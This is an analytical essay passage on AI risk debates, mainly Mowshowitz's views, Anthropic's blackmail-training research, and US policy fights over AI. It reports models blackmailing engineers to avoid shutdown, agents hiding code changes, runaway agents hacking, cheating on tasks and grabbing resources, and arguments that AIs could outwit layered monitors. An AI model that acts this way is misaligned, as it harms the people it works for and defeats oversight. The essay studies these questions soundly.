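Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*, which examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, while the dilemmas had them act on their own using software tools. Without relevant training, the models fell back on what they had learned from human writing, probably including science fiction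 about dangerous AIs. This counts against Law's argument, because human writing contains bad examples as well as good values.

The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved across three such dilemmas. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
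| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice examples worked best for the amount of data used, although the AI in those examples only talks with someone about that person's problem. It also improved behaviour most on a broader assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the test was less useful than the table suggests, because it didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

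In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This cut the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind survived later reinforcement learning, and alignment continued to improve during it. That counts against Mowshowitz's view that more reinforcement learning makes models less aligned, though he had allowed for the possibility that someone would do something to counter the effect.

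These results don't support alignment by default in Alexander's sense, since ordinary training left a gap that Anthropic had to work to close. But the remedy was better training data, so alignment at the level of these models seems to take effort but not a breakthrough.

Whether that remains true for stronger models depends on how well the training generalises. Lindsey, who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is less encouraging. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carries over and some doesn't. Together, these sources suggest that Mowshowitz has good reason to worry about unfamiliar situations, but less reason for his near-certainty.

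His own view had not softened by October 2026. A section of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is titled "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved". He writes there that Anthropic is great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that "things look rather grim for everyone" if they are well beyond those methods.

### Do people ignore the warning signs?

Patel doubted that a conspiracy of AIs could stay secret, because sooner or later one of them would slip up. Kokotajlo answered that this happens in the scenario, and that in one ending the company patches over the problem. Alexander thought people would get used to each new warning. He said that ten years earlier they would have taken an AI's lies as proof of danger, but now AIs lie all the time and everyone knows why. He recalled that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened to kill a reporter, and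 that people had shrugged it off.

Mowshowitz agrees and has a series of posts on such incidents, *[N] Boats and a Helicopter*. The title alludes to the joke about a man in a flood who turns away every rescuer because he is waiting for God to save him. Mowshowitz thinks the incidents so far show where things are heading, though they weren't reason to stop using the models. He thinks companies may well shrug off such problems or patch them again "when it counts".

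Anthropic's work on blackmail only partly fits his argument. Training Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the blackmail test was the kind of patch he has in mind, but the company's researchers noticed that it was shallow and looked for something better. In later tests that Anthropic published, some agents in simulated workplaces still altered records or hid changes to code.

The events of summer 2026 were a harder test. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026) summarizes them. AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August the situation turned out to be much worse than the first announcements had implied.

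Anthropic had its own incidents, in which Claude hacked strangers. It told Congress that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, the company later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

That looks a lot like the pattern Mowshowitz predicted, except that, according to Lindsey, his team has put significant effort into finding out why such incidents happen and explaining them publicly. Halberstadt still expects commercial pressure to prevail, with companies finding "cheap tricks that appear to work" but then fail in new situations.

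### Would the AIs act together?

Patel's final argument was that AIs might not unite against people. Theorists have often predicted that one group, such as the working class, would unite against another, but this mostly hasn't happened. Alexander replied that people have wiped out other groups throughout history, usually when one side was much stronger and everyone could tell who was on which side. Kokotajlo added that copies of an AI are far more alike than the members of any human group.

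Mowshowitz thinks being identical is enough for copies of an AI to coordinate. Copies facing the same choice will probably choose the same thing, so each can reason as if it were deciding for all of them. They could then cooperate without meeting or even thinking of themselves as a group. But they would still need a reason to coordinate against people. Their likeness also helps people, who learn something about all the copies if they catch one misbehaving.

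His other answer is that people would lose even if the AIs fought each other. Kokotajlo pointed out that Cortés conquered Mexico even though he had to break off to fight Spaniards sent to arrest him. Mowshowitz compares the AIs to elephants fighting and people to the ground beneath them. This argument is persuasive once AIs are much stronger than people. Before then, people might be able to use some AIs to watch others.

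Mowshowitz told Labenz that such layers of supervision would all fail at about the same time, because an AI clever enough to get past one could get past the rest. He compared such an AI to a superhero who looks through millions of possible futures and picks one where he wins. This is an intuition about very capable AI, and it gives little indication of how long supervision would work before AI became that capable.

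Patel later described the runaway agents at OpenAI as a series of secret AI "civilizations". According to Yudkowsky and colleagues' summary of his account, swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. So AIs can act together against their developers' wishes. But these agents also argued, pressured one another and chose leaders, which sounds more like human politics than the automatic agreement Mowshowitz expected.

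## Who does he think should control advanced AI?

Even if developers could reliably make AI do what they want, someone would still have to decide what it should do. Kokotajlo and Alexander expect the White House and the leading AI company to decide this between themselves. Mowshowitz worries about that too, but he is more afraid that people will lose the ability to decide at all.

### A deal with the White House

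A Washington journalist had told Patel that the politicians the journalist talked to weren't aware of the possibility of much stronger AI. Kokotajlo replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the leading company would probably choose to alert the president. If it hid that AIs had taken over its research, a whistleblower might tell him anyway, and he might seize the company in anger. A friendly president could waive regulations and slow down competitors. Alexander added that AI might be so unpopular by then that the company would need the president to fend off hostile laws.

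The two sides would then bargain. The president could threaten to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry. The chief executive could threaten to fight him in court and in public. Kokotajlo expects both to prefer a contract that shares power, and in the scenario a committee of their appointees votes on what goals to give the superintelligence. Congress and the courts are not involved. Kokotajlo thinks this would be bad and offered it only as a prediction. Mowshowitz said little about it, except that the world had changed so much in other ways that "the calculus here will be very different".

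In February 2026 a real dispute went the other way. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Rosen (2026) recounts that the Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a senior Pentagon official called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a God-complex", and President Trump announced a government-wide ban on the company's tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American company.

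Anthropic sued over two such designations, which rest on different laws. According to Lawfare, Judge Lin in California temporarily blocked one in March, and the two sides later agreed that the case was ready for a final ruling. Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court in Washington as finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". The court had earlier refused to suspend the designation, saying that it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgement on national security during a war.

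Kokotajlo correctly identified the means each side could use against the other, but he expected both to hold them in reserve. Instead, they fought in public and in court, over AI far weaker than the scenario's. Both sides would have more to lose from a fight over superintelligence, so a quiet deal is still possible, though it is harder to imagine one with this particular company.

Kokotajlo and Alexander were more accurate about what would get the government's attention. In their story, it is the discovery that AI can hack as well as the best people. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits Anthropic's Mythos, a model with that skill, with turning the administration back towards safety testing. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports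 that on 12 June Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company complied by disabling both models for everyone. Kokotajlo had expected the leading company to get favours, but Anthropic got new restrictions.

### Should the government take over?

Patel suspected that people worried about AI would come to regret supporting nationalisation. He compared this to Covid, which the LessWrong community saw coming early, but some of its members called for strict lockdowns that they later thought had done more harm than good. He argued that nationalisation would take power from the people who care most about safety and give it to officials who care more about beating China. It might also push China to race harder.

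Kokotajlo had once opposed nationalisation for the same reasons. He came to favour it as he lost faith in the companies, and still did at the time of the interview, though he was unsure and had little hope that the government would act well. Alexander said that if superintelligence were due in 2040, he would fall back on his general views about government and private industry. With only a few years to go, he said, everyone knows who the leaders are. He saw little difference between a secretive agency and an autocratic company except for the people running them, and said company leaders had made "slightly better noises" about alignment.

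Mowshowitz thought AI companies were clearly better to have in control of advanced AI than politicians, but not obviously better than permanent national security officials. He didn't want nationalisation "right now". More surprisingly, he claimed that those officials will take the danger very seriously when the time comes, because they are used to seeing new technology as a possible threat. Part of his evidence is private conversations, which nobody else can check. His claim assumes that politicians don't wreck the institutions first, and he didn't expect calmer judgment to prevail among the current leadership.

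He applied these views when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. In *Anthropic and the Department of War* (2026), written just before the deadline, he warned that full use of the Defense Production Act could amount to "quasi-nationalization" of the leading AI company. He thought so many of its technical staff would quit that the government would be left with a shell. He would have accepted a narrow use of the law that only changed the contract's wording, but he preferred to leave the contract alone or end it amicably, since it was worth $200 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. He also thought the Pentagon had probably dropped the idea of calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the Pentagon later did so.

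Alexander's test, which judges by the people in charge, clearly weighs against letting the current government run an AI company. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, he wrote that the government had shown it couldn't use the supply-chain law responsibly, and that no reasonable person expected this Pentagon to follow the law carefully. Mowshowitz's prediction about career officials is harder to judge. The government did react to Mythos, but the threat was hacking, which security agencies already understand. The government has yet to show the same concern about losing control of an AI.

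### What companies should have to reveal

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He said people worried about AI had hoped that a responsible company would reach human-level AI first and use its lead to work on safety, so publishing research would only help its rivals. He no longer believes the leader would do this. Many people at the companies think their AIs will be fine, or that they can work out any problems as they go. Mowshowitz comments that "no, it wouldn't be fine", and that improvising has a small chance of working. Secrecy would also leave the problem to perhaps ten alignment experts inside one company, whereas Kokotajlo would like a hundred or more across many organisations to check each other's work.

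Patel worried that strict rules would backfire. If regulators punished a company whenever its AI said it wanted to do something bad, the company would train the AI to stop saying so. Kokotajlo, who had worried about the same example, summed up the problem as "the government lacks the expertise and the companies lack the right incentives". He and Alexander therefore favour disclosure rules. They want companies to explain why anyone should trust their AIs, to tell the public when AIs have taken over their research, and to leave employees free to raise the alarm. Kokotajlo would also make every company publish a model spec and let an independent party inspect anything it withholds. He praised OpenAI for publishing its spec, but noted that it allows for secret overriding instructions, which he guessed were mundane, such as rules about bioweapons.

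Alexander's example of why this matters was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A user got it to reveal an instruction not to say anything bad about Musk, and xAI withdrew it after an outcry. The public found out only because the instruction was in a prompt that the chatbot could repeat. If xAI had trained the same bias into the model, there might have been no text to find. That is a good reason to require specs, although a spec only describes what a company says it intends. Alexander also pointed out that a misaligned AI could reinterpret its spec, much as people have reinterpreted the US Constitution.

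Mowshowitz agrees with this approach. The regulations he had supported by then dealt with transparency, liability for harm and building government expertise, and didn't tell companies which methods to use. Some of this approach is now law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. Neither law requires companies to publish a model spec, so Kokotajlo's main proposal remains voluntary.

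By 2026 Mowshowitz went further. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, about the White House's veto on wider access to Mythos, he wrote that government review before release would eventually be necessary, "perhaps soon or even now". He wanted it to cover only the biggest models of the leading companies, with formal procedures that are hard to abuse. The obvious place for it was CAISI, a government body that already had testing agreements with five companies. Instead, he saw officials deciding case by case, which favours companies with connections and invites corruption. He blamed those who had shouted down every earlier attempt to prepare.

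This fits his earlier call for government expertise, but the power to block releases is much greater than the power to demand information. The government has already mixed safety with other aims. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a directive of 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. OpenAI reportedly limited its release of GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request. An official who can delay a company's next model can also punish the company for refusing a contract. Formal procedures would make that harder but not impossible.

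### China and Plan A

Kokotajlo thinks it would be terrible if China got superintelligence first, so the United States can't slow down much by itself. But he thinks an all-out race would end with people losing control of their AIs. He wants to put more effort into alignment without letting China take the lead, and then have the powerful people involved agree to share control.

Mowshowitz doubts that AI development can go slowly enough to be safe and still fast enough to stay ahead of China. Both are possible only if making AI safe takes less time than the leader can lose without falling behind. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leader is a few months ahead and the safety work takes a couple of months, so there is enough time. If the work took two years, no speed would achieve both. Nobody knows how long it would take, and Mowshowitz adds that even at the right speed, the technical problems would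 still have to be solved.

An agreement with China would give both countries more time. In May 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. In *AI #117*, Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by this answer. He read it as an offer to pause if a pause was necessary and China paused too, and called it "an opening bid". That reading is generous, since Vance made no offer, but he did say that a pause depended on China when he could easily have dismissed the idea.

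The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have since written their own proposal, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A". It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments jointly control the supply of AI chips, track where the chips are, audit every data centre, and share their research. Each side can destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down. Companies still build AIs as capable as top human experts fairly quickly, then hold off on anything stronger while society adjusts.

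Mowshowitz discussed Plan A at length in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He doesn't endorse the plan, but he wants people to work on it seriously. He accepts that it makes no sense to anyone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, and says they should oppose it. He thinks the strongest criticism is that Plan A overestimates how quickly AI will transform the economy, though slower growth wouldn't much change its recommendations. Another objection he calls strong is that alignment may be too hard for the plan to work. Nate Soares, for instance, doubts that it would succeed as written, but thinks it might produce the evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development completely.

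Several readers also objected that the two countries might have no deal to make, because China would never agree to stay behind and the United States would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz concedes that finding terms would be difficult "at best". He answers that agreements often look impossible until the pressure is great enough, just as governments that would never have considered lockdowns in January 2020 imposed them within weeks. That example shows how quickly a government can change its own policy, but it is weaker evidence about two rivals who have to trust each other's inspections.

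### Too much control or too little

Some of the angriest reactions to Plan A were about freedom. The author Ramez Naam called it "a recipe for authoritarianism" that violated the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, whatever its creators intended. Mowshowitz replied that Naam was comparing the plan with a world where unrestricted AI happens to turn out well, and had offered no alternative in case it doesn't.

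This reply rests on an argument Mowshowitz had made in his commentary on the interview. Kokotajlo had said that even people who aren't worried about misaligned AI should worry about a few people ending up with all the power. Mowshowitz thinks this is half the problem. He uses [X] to mean people's ability to coordinate and steer events together. Too much of it, he argues, makes everything depend on what the people in control want, while too little lets the AIs or competitive pressure determine the future, whatever people want.

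He thinks it is a "crucial mistake" to assume that solving alignment would remove the second danger. Even if every AI faithfully serves its owner, companies and armies that let their AIs make decisions will beat those that wait for human approval. Each owner then has to hand over more authority or lose to someone who will. People in the field call this gradual disempowerment, a loss of control through many separate decisions rather than a sudden takeover.

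Alexander wondered whether a superintelligence that was never wrong might end political quarrels, since everyone could ask it what a policy would do. Patel doubted that leaders would listen, because presidents can already ask good economists about tariffs. Mowshowitz expects people to listen, as his group did in the wargame, which he took as a sign of where things are heading. He thinks those who refused would lose "all fights" to those who followed the advice, until the only people with any influence were doing what the AIs told them. He considers this inevitable unless people do "something big" to stop it.

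A wargame is weak evidence, because players risk nothing by trusting an AI for an afternoon. People can also take advice without giving up control. A patient who follows a doctor's orders still decides whether to get treated, and an aligned AI could warn its owner that the next step would be hard to undo. But Mowshowitz's argument doesn't depend on people being foolish, because an owner who is the only one to heed that warning will still fall behind the others. Only a rule that binds everyone would let people stop, so he is right that aligned AI would not make coordination unnecessary. It might make coordination easier, and he says elsewhere in the post that it should help if everyone has a superintelligence. He doesn't explain how people could rely on AIs to negotiate for them without giving up more of the control they are trying to keep.

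The weak point of [X] is that it puts two separate questions on one scale, how much people can steer and how many of them have a say. Kokotajlo wants the legislature to have real power over what goes into an AI's spec, which would spread control without necessarily weakening it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar point about Plan A. If any of several countries can shut down computing for everyone, none of them can use that power to cut off its enemies and spare itself. Mowshowitz accepts that some ways of coordinating are better than others, and he agreed with Buterin that the details can improve the trade-off but not eliminate it.

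Writing about the quarrel over Anthropic, he said that if the executive branch could use the AI systems of the near future without restrictions, it would be "the effective end of the Republic". But he considered which regime people end up with secondary to whether they would be "around and in control to have a regime at all". That ranking makes sense if, as he believes, losing control to AI is both likely and permanent. A reader who thinks losing control is unlikely has good reason to reverse it, especially after seeing how this government used the powers it already had.

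### Minds that people might create

Patel also feared that digital minds, which may make up most future minds, could suffer on the scale of factory farming without anyone intending to be cruel. Kokotajlo suggested spreading power more widely, because if one person in ten cares about how AIs are treated, a large enough group of decision-makers will include some who bargain on their behalf. Mowshowitz replied that this works only if the group can also enforce its agreements. Otherwise, whoever gains an advantage by mistreating digital minds will do it anyway.

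He then suggested that if AIs have experiences that matter, people may have to choose between losing control of the future to them, doing terrible things to them, and not creating them. He strongly prefers not creating them. His reasoning is brief but can be filled in. Minds that anyone can copy would soon outnumber people, so giving them equal rights would give them control of the future, and denying them those rights would be unjust.

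There are other possibilities. People could create a limited number of such minds, treat them well and share some power with them. Developers might also create minds that enjoy their work and have no wish to rule, though some philosophers would consider it wrong in itself to design a contented servant. Mowshowitz could answer that neither arrangement would last, because anyone who made more copies or treated them worse would gain an advantage. His three options are therefore best read as a prediction about which arrangements would last, and he says only that people "may well" face this choice.

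The option he prefers, a ban on creating digital minds, has the same difficulty. It would need enforcement everywhere, including against the small private systems that Patel imagined somebody running in a backyard. Alexander suggested that an AI could watch for such abuses and keep everything else it saw private, but that would mean placing enormous trust in one system. There is also no agreed test for whether an AI has experiences, so a company could create such minds without knowing it. To rule that out, people might have to stop well short of superintelligence, a much larger sacrifice than the phrase "don't create those minds" suggests.
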